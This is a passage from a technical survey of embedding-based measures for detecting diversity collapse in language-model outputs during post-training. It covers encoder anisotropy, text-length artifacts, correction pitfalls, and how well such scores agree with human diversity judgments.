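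The flattening of 1 − 1/k probably explains part of the poor result. In the ideal case the average distance always rises with the number of categories, but going from 40 categories to 50 raises it by only 0.005. If the new topics lie slightly closer to the existing ones, the order flips. The labels were also noisy, and when one of the researchers checked 750 of the sentences, about 18% weren't really about their assigned topic, though the noise was similar across the five levels.

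The advice is sound for comparing large collections of text, which is what EmbDivBench tests, but it applies less well to an alarm. Every dataset in the benchmark had 10,000 single sentences. A set of sixteen answers to one prompt can't contain 50 categories, and the answers may be whole essays or stories. More importantly, the benchmark scored only the order of the datasets, not the size of the differences between them. An alarm depends on how large a change is compared with the ordinary noise between checkpoints, and a measure could get a perfect score on EmbDivBench while differing by only a thousandth from one dataset to the next.

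Graph Entropy is high when each output is about equally far from all the others. The calculation divides each output's distances to the others by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up these entropies across all outputs. Dividing by the sum removes the overall scale, so halving every distance doesn't change the score. Sixteen near-copies, all 0.05 apart, would get the maximum score. Collapse can shrink all the distances uniformly, so Graph Entropy shouldn't serve as an alarm on its own.

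### Other summaries of the same distances

Several other measures use the same embeddings. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* checked its average distances against some of these measures on pools of 150 ideas.

Nearest-neighbor distance is the average distance from each output to the one most like it. It drops quickly when a model starts to produce near-duplicates, even if the rest of the set is widely spread. EmbDivBench recommends it for measuring variety, under the name Chamfer distance. But one close copy of each output is enough to bring it nearly to zero. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova that uses the sum of these distances, fifteen identical points and one outlier scored higher than eight different points that each appeared twice.

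Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion avoids that problem. The minimum spanning tree connects all n outputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, and the dispersion is the average length of those links. Links between copies have zero length, so only links between modes add to the total. If the outputs cover k modes at mutual distance 1, the dispersion is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which grows steadily with k instead of flattening out. Sixteen random draws from ten equally likely modes cover about eight of them on average, and draws from five modes cover nearly all five. Losing half the modes would therefore lower the dispersion from about 0.48 to 0.26, a much larger relative fall than the drop in average pairwise distance from 0.90 to 0.80. The dispersion also depends on n, so a developer has to keep n fixed.

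The table compares these measures on the two sets from the start of the section and on the sixteen near-copies.

| Measure | Two answers, eight copies each | Sixteen answers, all 0.533 apart | Sixteen near-copies, all 0.05 apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.05 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0 | 0.533 | 0.05 |
| Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion | 0.067 | 0.533 | 0.05 |
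| Graph Entropy | 33.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

To compute region entropy, the researcher pools the outputs for a prompt from all the conditions under comparison and clusters them into K regions. Each condition's score is the entropy of its distribution of outputs across the regions, divided by ln K. The score is 1 if the outputs are spread evenly across all the regions and 0 if they all land in one. A condition whose outputs are split evenly between two of ten regions scores 0.30.

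Region entropy responds directly to variety and balance, and the share of answers in each region shows which kind of answer has disappeared. The regions have to stay the same for every checkpoint. A clustering algorithm set to find ten regions will usually find ten even in a collapsed set, so clustering each checkpoint separately could hide the collapse completely. The number of regions, K, is also a somewhat arbitrary choice.

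Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, argue that any measure at a single scale will miss something. Their alternative, magnitude, is an effective number of points that depends on a zoom setting. The count rises from one for any set when zoomed far out to the number of distinct outputs when zoomed far in. With two tight clusters, it would stay near two over a range of zoom settings. The overall score is the area under the curve of count against zoom. The method requires removing exact duplicates first, which is awkward when the goal is to detect repetition.

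Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined 14 existing diversity measures and found that none meets all three of their requirements: increasing any distance must raise the score, replacing a duplicate with something new must raise it, and tiny changes in the distances must not make it jump. The average distance fails the requirement about duplicates, as the piled-up corners show. The Vendi score fails it too, and can also drop when a distance increases.

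They constructed two measures that do, but these take too long to compute for large sets. That hardly matters for sixteen outputs, since one of the two requires checking about 65,000 subsets, which a computer can do quickly. They didn't test either measure on real outputs.

For now, it seems sensible to compute several of the simple measures together. Once the texts are embedded, the Vendi score and the spanning tree take almost no extra computation for sixteen outputs. If the average distance holds steady while the nearest-neighbor distance and the tree dispersion fall, the model is probably repeating a few widely separated answers.

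### A measure without an encoder

All these measures inherit whatever errors the encoder makes. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, avoid the encoder by using a base language model to measure repetition. They give the model the prompt and then the responses one after another, and record the surprise at each response, which is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the text under the model's predictions. If the responses repeat one another, the later ones become easy to predict and the surprise drops, whereas the earlier ones help little if the responses are truly different.

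The team measures how surprising the last response is, averaged over many random orderings of the responses. Random characters would also be surprising, so the team multiplies this measure by a coherence term, which is low when the individual responses look improbable on their own.

In one test, they asked for a short piece about rain and built sets of twenty responses in one to ten formats, such as haiku, recipes and computer code. The surprise of the last response rose with every added format, from 9.3 total bits with one format to 77.8 with ten. They also measured OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same family as those Karouzos and colleagues studied, at successive stages of training. On general instruction prompts, the final score was 0.48 for the base model, 0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.29 after preference optimization and 0.28 after reinforcement learning.

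The coherence term doesn't always work. With one of the two scoring models, scrambled text from several modes scored higher (0.29) than coherent text from several modes (0.19). The score also depends on the scoring model and the number of responses. It does worse than a good encoder on sets that people have labeled for diversity, and it is slower, since scoring ten responses with fifty orderings takes sixty passes through the base model. It is useful to a developer mainly because its mistakes are likely to differ from an encoder's, so a fall in both scores is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the embeddings.

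## How the embedding model and text length change the score

An average distance of 0.2 can describe a nearly collapsed set of outputs or a collection of unrelated sentences, depending on the encoder. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) embedded the same sentences with three popular encoders and averaged the distances between them. The average settled at about 0.8 with mpnet, 0.6 with BGE-large and 0.2 with E5-large. E5-large's distances occupy a small part of the scale, but the three encoders do roughly equally well in practical tasks, so the low average doesn't make E5-large a bad encoder.

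### Anisotropy and the random-pair baseline

Most encoders crowd their embeddings around one direction. This crowding, known as anisotropy, makes even unrelated texts look similar. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would usually be close to a right angle apart, with a cosine similarity near 0. The random-pair baseline measures the strength of this effect as the average cosine similarity between unrelated texts, which researchers usually estimate by drawing random pairs from a large collection.

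Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the baseline on Reddit comments as 0.924 for DeBERTa, 0.520 for BGE and 0.111 for mpnet. BGE and mpnet are sentence encoders, models trained to give similar texts similar vectors. DeBERTa is a general-purpose language model without that training, and Liu and Shu got its embedding of a text by averaging the text's token vectors (mean pooling).

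The distance between unrelated comments was 0.076 under DeBERTa, 0.480 under BGE and 0.889 under mpnet. A set of answers with an average distance of 0.10 would therefore look more varied than unrelated comments under DeBERTa but close to collapse under mpnet. An alarm that fires when the average similarity passes 0.88 would go off on unrelated comments under DeBERTa.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, describe the crowding as a nearly constant vector that each encoder adds to every text's embedding. They averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. If the embeddings were evenly spread, the mean vector would have a length near zero. In the five encoders they compared most closely, its length ranged from 0.19 for MiniLM to 0.85 for a version of E5-large, and it hardly changed with the language or the prompt. By the sum-vector shortcut, the average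 similarity in a large collection is almost exactly the squared length of its mean vector. That gives baseline similarities of about 0.04 for MiniLM and 0.72 for E5, so unrelated sentences are on average 0.96 apart under MiniLM and 0.28 apart under E5.

On Hugging Face's *e5 large* page, the developers tell users to expect similarities between about 0.7 and 1.0, and attribute this narrow range to a training temperature of 0.01, which is unrelated to sampling temperature. During training, the encoder has to pick out the text that matches a given one from a group of others, and the similarities are divided by the temperature before being converted to probabilities. At 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in similarity makes the right text about 148 times as probable as a wrong one. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the same site, one of the developers says that the sentence-transformers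 library uses 0.05 by default, at which the same lead makes the right text only 2.7 times as probable. Because tiny differences in similarity are enough for E5, training puts little pressure on it to spread its vectors out.

The baseline also depends on the texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) calculates it for 19 encoders on sentences from seven test sets. The table lists some of those figures alongside Liu and Shu's for Reddit comments and for answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

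| Encoder | Reddit comments | Stack Exchange answers | Test-set sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | not measured | not measured | 0.996 |
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.93 | not measured |
| E5-large | not measured | not measured | 0.696 |
| BGE-base | 0.520 | 0.48 | 0.316 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

The Reddit comments came from two forums about American politics, so "unrelated" comments often shared a subject, which probably explains some of the difference. A developer therefore needs a baseline from the same kind of text as the monitored outputs, not one copied from a paper. Pairs of answers to different prompts in the monitoring set would work.

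### Why longer texts look more alike

A little algebra shows how length can raise similarity. Suppose an encoder embedded a text by averaging the vectors of its k sentences, and any two different sentences had a similarity of about S, whether or not they came from the same text. The dot product of two such averages would also be about S. But an average of k vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than 1, with a squared length of (1 + (k − 1)S)/k. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so the similarity of the two texts would be

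kS/(1 + (k − 1)S).

With S = 0.3, one-sentence texts have a similarity of 0.30, five-sentence texts 0.68 and twenty-sentence texts 0.90. The average distance therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.10, even though the writers choose their sentences the same way. If each text repeats one sentence k times, the average of its sentence vectors is that sentence's own vector, and the similarity stays at 0.30.

Gao and colleagues tested this difference with BGE-large, which processes a whole text at once instead of averaging its sentences. They lengthened each sentence up to tenfold by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences from the same collection. On scientific abstracts, repetition lowered the average distance slightly, adding the following sentences lowered it more, and adding random sentences lowered it most, by about three times as much as repetition.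 Mixing content within a text therefore appears to affect the distance more than length alone does.

Mixing in other sentences also damaged the information in the embeddings more than repetition did. Gao and colleagues searched the lengthened texts for each original sentence. When the texts only repeated a sentence, the search almost always ranked the right text first. When each text contained one other sentence, it did so about 70% of the time, and less often with longer texts.

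Longer answers usually cover more points, so they resemble the mixed texts more than the repeated ones. If a model used to give one idea per answer and now lists five, its average distance could fall even though it expresses more ideas than before. The average distance can't distinguish this case from real convergence, where all sixteen answers list the same five ideas.

Repetition does have some effect in real encoders. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), the similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 after each question was repeated many times. Zhou and Dai (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, attribute the effect to attention, which mixes the tokens' vectors with one another in each layer of a transformer. In a long text, this mixing removes more of the differences between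 tokens, so long texts end up with more similar embeddings. Adjusting the attention improved their encoders' scores on two standard benchmarks by only about 1%.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested each component of an embedding for correlation with text length over 4,410 examples and found no correlation strong enough to shift cosine similarity. But a length signal can be spread weakly across many components, and testing them one at a time could miss it. Liu and Shu tested a combination of components, the similarity between a comment and the mean of the whole collection. It had a correlation of 0.52 with the logarithm of the comment's length under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. The two studies also used different encoders, so both findings may be right.

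Some encoders ignore the end of a long text. Tieman and Markou (2026) note in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that MiniLM processes only the first 256 tokens, usually fewer than 200 words. Sixteen stories that opened alike and then diverged would look collapsed under MiniLM.

### A trend that was mostly comment length

Liu and Shu re-examined a finding from Liu's earlier work on whether political discussion became more uniform after ChatGPT appeared. That work used DeBERTa to measure the average similarity of each group's comments month by month, across 6.06 million comments posted to the forums r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal between 2019 and 2025. Among right-leaning users of the conservative forum, similarity had been falling for years, but after December 2022 it was 0.0081 above its earlier trend. It changed far less among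 left-leaning users of the liberal forum. The result looked like a one-sided effect of AI, and it held up under several statistical designs.

The right-leaning users' comments had also become shorter, falling from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stabilizing. If short comments score as less similar than long ones, this change in length would make similarity fall and then level off just when ChatGPT arrived.

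Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the average similarity rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, a change eight times the size of the reported effect. Distance, or one minus similarity, fell from 0.096 to 0.032, so the same comments appeared to lose two thirds of their diversity. With BGE, similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

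Cutting a comment to ten words removes content as well as length, so truncation alone can't isolate the effect of length. Liu and Shu therefore ran a length-only placebo, replacing every comment in a sample of 915,225 with a random comment of similar length from any group and any month. This kept the pattern of lengths but not the original topics, authors, politics or dates. In the real sample, the two groups' shifts after December 2022 differed by 0.0089. Over fifty rounds, the placebo gave an average difference of 0.0072, or 81% of that. For right-leaning users, the placebo's monthly values had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones.

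Liu and Shu also ran a simulation that held content constant. For each month, they drew comments from the same pool of 8,000 long ones and cut them to the lengths of the comments users wrote that month. This reproduced 78% of the difference with DeBERTa and 96% with BGE. With mpnet, the real difference was much smaller, at 0.0031, and the simulated one was 0.0032, so length could account for all of it. A sentence encoder whose score barely changes in the truncation test can therefore still produce a small false trend.

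To remove the artifact, Liu and Shu sorted the comments into five bands by length, computed the average similarity within each band, and averaged the five results. The difference between the groups was then no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders. The corrected measure still detected that the comments of the two political camps moved closer together between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT.

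The original statistics were also weaker than they looked, because the test gave a significant result in 10% to 15% of simulated series with no length change, instead of the nominal 5%. Liu and Shu chose their corrections after seeing the artifact, but the placebo and the simulation support the same conclusion, and the explanation is simple.

The average similarity is the squared length of the mean vector, so Liu and Shu could also split it exactly into contributions from perpendicular directions. The leading direction accounted for 99.9% of it under DeBERTa, 99.4% under BGE and 94.4% under mpnet. They treat such a high share as a warning sign, but mpnet's share is high too, and mpnet was the least affected by text length. Because the average similarity depends only on the mean vector, one direction will often account for most of it even in a good encoder. It seems more important to check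 whether that direction's contribution correlates with text length. It did under DeBERTa and BGE, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.88. Under mpnet, the length signal was in minor directions.

The artifact appeared again in 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites, this time because the texts grew longer. After November 2022, similarity under DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations on two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux. The length placebo jumped even more, by 1.9 and 2.1. Fairly small changes in length were enough, since answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. On these answers, similarity under BGE barely changed with length, while similarity under mpnet fell as length increased up to about 40 words. A developer can't predict even the direction of the bias without testing the encoder on the relevant texts.

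### How a correction can reverse a real effect

Since a shared vector causes the crowding, one remedy is to subtract it, which is called centering. Centering alone does not change the average squared distance between embeddings, because the subtracted vector cancels: (x − m) − (y − m) = x − y. Most researchers who center therefore also renormalize, rescaling each centered vector to length 1 before they compute cosines.

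Liu and Shu tested this on the 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where writers who saw AI ideas wrote stories that resembled one another more. Without correction, stories by writers who saw one AI idea scored as more similar under all three encoders, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centering and renormalization, the effect reversed under all three, and the AI-assisted stories looked more varied than the others by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

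Renormalization causes the reversal because it stretches short vectors the most. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the mean of the whole collection, so their centered vectors were shorter. Suppose two of these vectors have length 0.1 and are at a right angle, while the vectors of two unassisted stories have length 0.6 and are 60 degrees apart. Half the squared distance is 0.01 for the assisted pair and 0.18 for the unassisted pair. After renormalization, the cosine distance is 1.0 for the assisted pair and 0.5 for the unassisted pair, so the pair that was closer together now scores as farther apart.

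The same thing could happen with a collapsing model. If its answers move toward the typical answer, they may also move toward the mean of the pooled outputs. Centering with renormalization would then hide the collapse or even show a gain in diversity. Liu and Shu recommend measures without renormalization, such as the squared distance of each text from the center of its group, which recovered the effect in the stories. The plain average distance is already such a measure, because it equals the variance of the embeddings.

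Ren and colleagues got better results from a similar correction, but they used it for text classification. They removed the part of each embedding that lies along the mean direction and renormalized. This clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed it for none, although the gains were small. A classifier has to tell categories apart, so it doesn't matter if the correction exaggerates one group's spread relative to another's. They also tried whitening, a more thorough correction that rescales the embeddings until every direction has the same variance. It lowered the scores of all five encoders they tested it on, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

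### Checking a training run for the length artifact

Liu and Shu propose a protocol for anyone who wants to report a trend in average similarity:

- Report the random-pair baseline, along with the shares of the variance and of the average similarity that the leading directions carry.
- Use an encoder trained for sentence similarity.
- Control for length directly, for example by comparing texts within length bands, and don't rely on centering.
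- Run the length-only placebo and report it next to the main result.
- Separate a shared topic from a shared way of writing, because comments become more alike whenever everyone is discussing the same news.
- Repeat the analysis with several encoders and several starting dates, and check how often the statistical test fires when there is no effect.

They also surveyed 31 studies that use embedding similarity to measure homogenization. The 14 studies that compared groups at one time used sentence encoders or commercial embedding services, and none seemed to be at risk from the artifact. Six of the 12 studies that compared periods did, including one that compares successive releases of language models. A comparison of checkpoints has the same before-and-after design. Being at risk means only that the conditions for the artifact are present, not that the results are wrong.

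Most of the protocol can also be used during a training run. A fixed set of prompts already controls for topic, but length needs more attention because post-training often changes how much a model writes. If the encoder behaves as DeBERTa and BGE did on Reddit, longer answers would cause a false alarm for collapse, while shorter answers could hide a real loss of diversity.

Length bands are hard to use within a prompt, since sixteen outputs leave about three per band. The placebo is more practical. A developer could replace each output with one of similar length, drawn from all checkpoints' outputs for the same prompt, and check whether the average distance still falls. This works well only if every checkpoint produces a range of lengths. If answers lengthen steadily during training, nearly all the long replacements will come from late checkpoints. The placebo will then reproduce any real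 collapse along with the length effect, and the developer will attribute too much of the fall to length.

To check whether longer outputs are causing the score to fall, a developer can cut every output to the same number of words, say the first 100, and embed the texts again. If the score falls as much for the shortened outputs as for the full ones, growing length is probably not the cause. However, this check leaves out everything after the cut, including the endings of stories.

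Changes in text length are less likely to account for a large fall in the score than a small one. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average distance between stories fell by about 0.34 over post-training. Lengthening Reddit comments from 10 to 150 words changed the average by only 0.16 with BGE and by less than 0.03 with mpnet. Length may affect outputs for the same prompt differently from unrelated comments, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in the stories. It could more easily explain a fall of 0.02 early in training, and an early warning would depend on changes of about that size.

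### Where encoders agree and where they don't

Tieman and Markou compared three encoders on about 190,000 answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they computed the average distance between the two models' answers using MiniLM, an OpenAI encoder and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding. The three encoders ranked the pairs in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92.

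That is good agreement, but the test was easy because each distance averages over thousands of answers, which leaves little noise, and some of the 38 models differ greatly. Even then, the choice of encoder affected a conclusion. Tieman and Markou tested whether models with more distant answers share fewer wrong answers on other benchmarks when capability is held equal. The correlation was −0.02 with MiniLM, which is not significantly different from zero. It was about −0.1 with either the OpenAI encoder or Qwen3, which is small but statistically significant.

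Su and colleagues found less agreement when they repeated their EmbDivBench tests with other encoders. With MiniLM, the average distance did poorly at ordering datasets, both by the number of topics and by how evenly the texts were spread over them. With Qwen3, it did reasonably well at both. With E5-Mistral, a larger encoder from the E5 family, it did well on evenness but poorly on the number of topics. With an encoder built to capture writing style, the diversity measures couldn't detect differences in meaning, as expected.

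These results may differ because of the size of the differences being ranked. Some neighboring datasets in EmbDivBench have almost the same average distance, so a slight distortion in the encoder can swap their order. The differences within the 703 pairs of models were probably larger. Checkpoints from different stages of post-training may be as easy to rank as those models. But an alarm has to work on neighboring checkpoints in one training run, which are probably harder to rank, like the EmbDivBench datasets.

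Some other measures depend less on the encoder. On datasets that differed in how far apart their topics were, minimum-spanning-tree dispersion had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the true order across the three semantic encoders. Graph Entropy averaged 0.61 and fell to 0.50 with Qwen3.

### When to replace cosine

The cosine itself is sometimes the problem. Parupudi compared 19 ways of measuring the similarity of two embeddings, using the same 19 encoders and seven test sets as the baselines above. The test sets contain sentence pairs, each labeled with, for example, a similarity rating or whether one sentence paraphrases the other. A good measure should rank the pairs as the labels do.

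Whether an alternative measure beat cosine depended on how the encoder's variance was distributed across the components of its embedding. In ten encoders, no component held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, at least one component held more than 1%, and the best alternative improved the correlation by about 0.055. Most of these nine were general-purpose language models such as GPT-2, where one of the 768 components holds 41% of the variance.

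For encoders above the 1% line, Parupudi recommends a rank-based measure or one that adds up absolute differences, such as Manhattan distance. The rank-based measure replaces each entry of a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the ranks. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996, because the first entry dominates the others. Their rank correlation is 0.2, because the 100 counts only as the largest entry. A developer can convert each embedding to ranks, subtract the mean rank, and then compute the average distance as before, including with the sum-vector shortcut, because rank correlation is the cosine between these mean-subtracted rank vectors.

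Removing the ten directions with the most variance and still using cosine helped more than replacing cosine with another measure. On the nine crowded encoders, this raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse because those directions carry real information.

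An encoder with a high random-pair baseline doesn't necessarily need this treatment. E5-large has a baseline of 0.70, but its largest component holds only 0.2% of the variance. Its embeddings share a large constant part and vary evenly around it, so the similarities fall in a narrow range but stay in a sensible order. The training method isn't a reliable guide either. E5-Mistral was above the 1% line even though its developers trained it for similarity. This may be related to its odd results in EmbDivBench.

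For most developers, the simplest choice is a well-spread sentence encoder with plain cosine. Even with the best alternative measure, the crowded encoders fell well short of the others, which averaged 0.602 with plain cosine. This recommendation matters mainly to developers who take embeddings from a general-purpose language model to save a step. It would be a mistake to base an alarm on the internal vectors of the model in training, even though they need almost no extra compute, because the encoder would then change at every checkpoint.

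### What can be compared across encoders

If one model's answers are much more varied than another's, they will probably score as more varied whichever reasonable sentence encoder is used. The E5 developers (intfloat) similarly advise users that the relative order of the scores matters, rather than their absolute values.

Average distances from different encoders aren't directly comparable, and neither are percentage changes in them. In Liu and Shu's truncation test, the same change to the same comments lowered the average distance by 67% under DeBERTa and 29% under BGE, and never moved it by more than about 3% under mpnet. Percentage changes would match if encoders differed only in the constant vector they add to every embedding, but real encoders differ in other ways too. Dividing by the random-pair baseline's distance puts encoders on a more similar scale but can't remove differences like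 those in the truncation test, so a developer who switches encoders needs a new cut-off.

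## Whether the score agrees with human judgments of difference

The average distance usually agrees with human judgments of which of two sets of answers is more diverse when the difference is large, such as between five different answers and five rewordings of one answer. It is much less reliable for the small differences that an early alarm depends on.

### A test with a controlled amount of diversity

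Researchers often validate a quality metric by comparing it with human ratings, but in 2020 it was unclear whether people could rate the diversity of a set reliably. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) therefore tested metrics against a setting they controlled, which they called the diversity parameter. They varied this parameter while a model or a person produced sets of responses, then calculated each metric's rank correlation with it. One metric was the negative of the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses, computed with an SBERT encoder. This metric ranks sets in the same order as the average cosine distance.

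In their first test, Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. Language models wrote sets of ten story endings, replies to Reddit comments or completions of three-word prompts. The share of distinct word sequences in a set correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the task. The correlations were lower for the average distance (0.65 to 0.80) and for human ratings of diversity (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of a text rather than its content.

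The second test isolated content. Workers wrote five responses to a prompt, as different as they could make them, then picked one and reworded it five times. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a reworded set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table gives each measure's correlation with the type of set (varied or reworded) and, in brackets, the share of sets that the best possible cut-off would classify correctly.

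| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct word sequences | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Average distance | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Human ratings | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |

With only two types of set, even a perfect metric without ties would have a correlation of about 0.87, so the correlation for human ratings of story endings was close to the maximum. The average distance was two to eight percentage points less accurate than people, which is respectable. But the test compared two extremes, and a model in training goes from five different answers to one gradually.

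Human ratings have weaknesses too. In a pilot, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor responses and struggled to rate more than ten at once. People who rated a whole set did better than people who rated the similarity of each pair (0.81 against 0.74 for replies in the temperature test). Averaging over pairs may therefore miss something that people notice in the whole set, even when people rate the pairs.

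### Newer judges and encoders

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. In the task they used, a model gets a few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and has to write plausible sentences that use them all. Three language models wrote sets of four sentences. The team lowered the diversity of some sets by swapping in paraphrases, and lowered the quality of others by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words.

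GPT-4o supplied the reference ratings. When the team asked it which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second 87% of the time, even with the order randomized. The team therefore had it score each set separately from 1 to 5 and averaged five scores per set. Five trained annotators then compared 70 pairs of well-formed sets, and GPT-4o's preference matched an annotator's 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

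The average distance put 72% to 80% of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, depending on which model wrote the sentences. Self-BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, did so for 48% to 53%, about the rate expected by chance. But much of that gap came from nonsensical and shuffled sentences. On GPT-4-turbo's, the average distance matched GPT-4o on 81% of pairs and self-BLEU on 28%. On its well-formed sentences, the figures were 72% and 74%, so the encoder gave no advantage. On well-formed sentences from the other two models, the average distance did better than self-BLEU by three and eight points.

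A version of the Vendi score and nearest-neighbor distance both reached 80% on GPT-4-turbo's well-formed sentences, so the weakness there comes partly from the averaging. Agreement with people may be lower than these figures, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point, which are the hardest to order. GPT-4o is also an imperfect stand-in for people. If its errors were independent of the metric's, a metric that matched GPT-4o 77% of the time would match a human annotator only about 66% of the time.

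A better encoder might bring the score closer to human judgments. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, reused Tevet and Berant's human ratings with five encoders, including the one used in 2020 and two recent ones from the Qwen3 family. They compared their own measure, PLDiv, with the Vendi score and two others, but didn't test the average distance. In this experiment, PLDiv was a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in the minimum spanning tree, so it is closely related to minimum-spanning-tree dispersion.

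An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), reported that PLDiv matched human ratings best on all three tasks with the Qwen3 encoders. The later version describes story endings as an exception. Of the 203 rated sets of endings, 118 contained exact duplicates, and the number of unique endings correlated at 0.82 with the human ratings. PLDiv gives no weight to repeated copies, because each adds a link of zero length.

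On the 85 sets of endings without duplicates, correlations with the ratings were between 0.55 and 0.63 for PLDiv and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the Vendi score. Replacing the 2020 encoder with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder raised the Vendi score's correlation from 0.57 to 0.59. With so few sets, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.14, so these differences mean little. Still, if newer encoders agreed much better with people, the improvement should have been visible here. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation in the ratings.

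### Same approach, different wording

People often care about a more specific difference than overall variety. For example, two solutions to a math problem can look different but use the same method, or the reverse. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether diversity metrics can tell these cases apart. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take different points of view, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

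The researchers collected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems, with two same-approach and two different-approach pairs for each problem. Two annotators, from a group of seventeen with engineering-related degrees, labeled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Agreement was 91% on algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability. That is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, so what counts as a "different approach" is unclear in some areas. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

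Cosine distance made mistakes in both directions, sometimes placing same-approach pairs far apart and different-approach pairs close together. Lee and colleagues found two causes.

The first is shared scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as a restatement of the problem, common setup steps and answer formatting. On the median problem, an average word in a solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions to that problem. The embedding covers the whole text, but the part that shows the approach can be a small fraction of it. Cosine distance was much worse at distinguishing approaches on the half of the problems with more scaffolding than on the other half.

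The second cause is paraphrase. The team reworded each solution but kept its approach, making local changes such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These changes alone pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than the original different-approach pairs. Changing the whole presentation as well, for example from terse to wordy, added little to the distance.

Both problems could make an alarm unreliable. A standard layout or fixed wording can lower the average distance even when no approaches have been lost, and looser wording can hide a real loss.

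### One approach against several

To test metrics on more problems, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed. The team then selected 469 problems with at least three workable approaches and tested each metric on two sets of four solutions, one covering one more approach than the other. A metric passed if it scored the set with more approaches higher.

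The metrics were good at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. The average distance, computed with the larger Qwen3 encoder, followed this pattern for solutions from all three models tested. So did measures based on word sequences, equations and individual reasoning steps. The result was the same with four other encoders, with sets of six solutions, and on harder olympiad problems.

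Some of this drop is likely even with an excellent encoder, because the average distance levels off as approaches are added. The table shows this for sets of four outputs divided as evenly as possible among the approaches, with a distance of 0 between outputs that share an approach and 1 between outputs that don't.

| Approaches in the set | Average distance | Gain from the last approach added |
| --- | --- | --- |
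| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.167 |

Adding a second approach raises the average four times as much as adding a third or a fourth does, so the same noise in the distances causes far more errors when comparing two approaches with three, or three with four. Lee and colleagues blame the distances rather than the averaging, because cosine distance was also the worst of three measures at judging whether a single pair shared an approach. The distances and the averaging probably both contribute.

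A collapsing model goes through these comparisons in reverse, so an alarm based on the average distance will tend to miss the disappearance of the first approaches.
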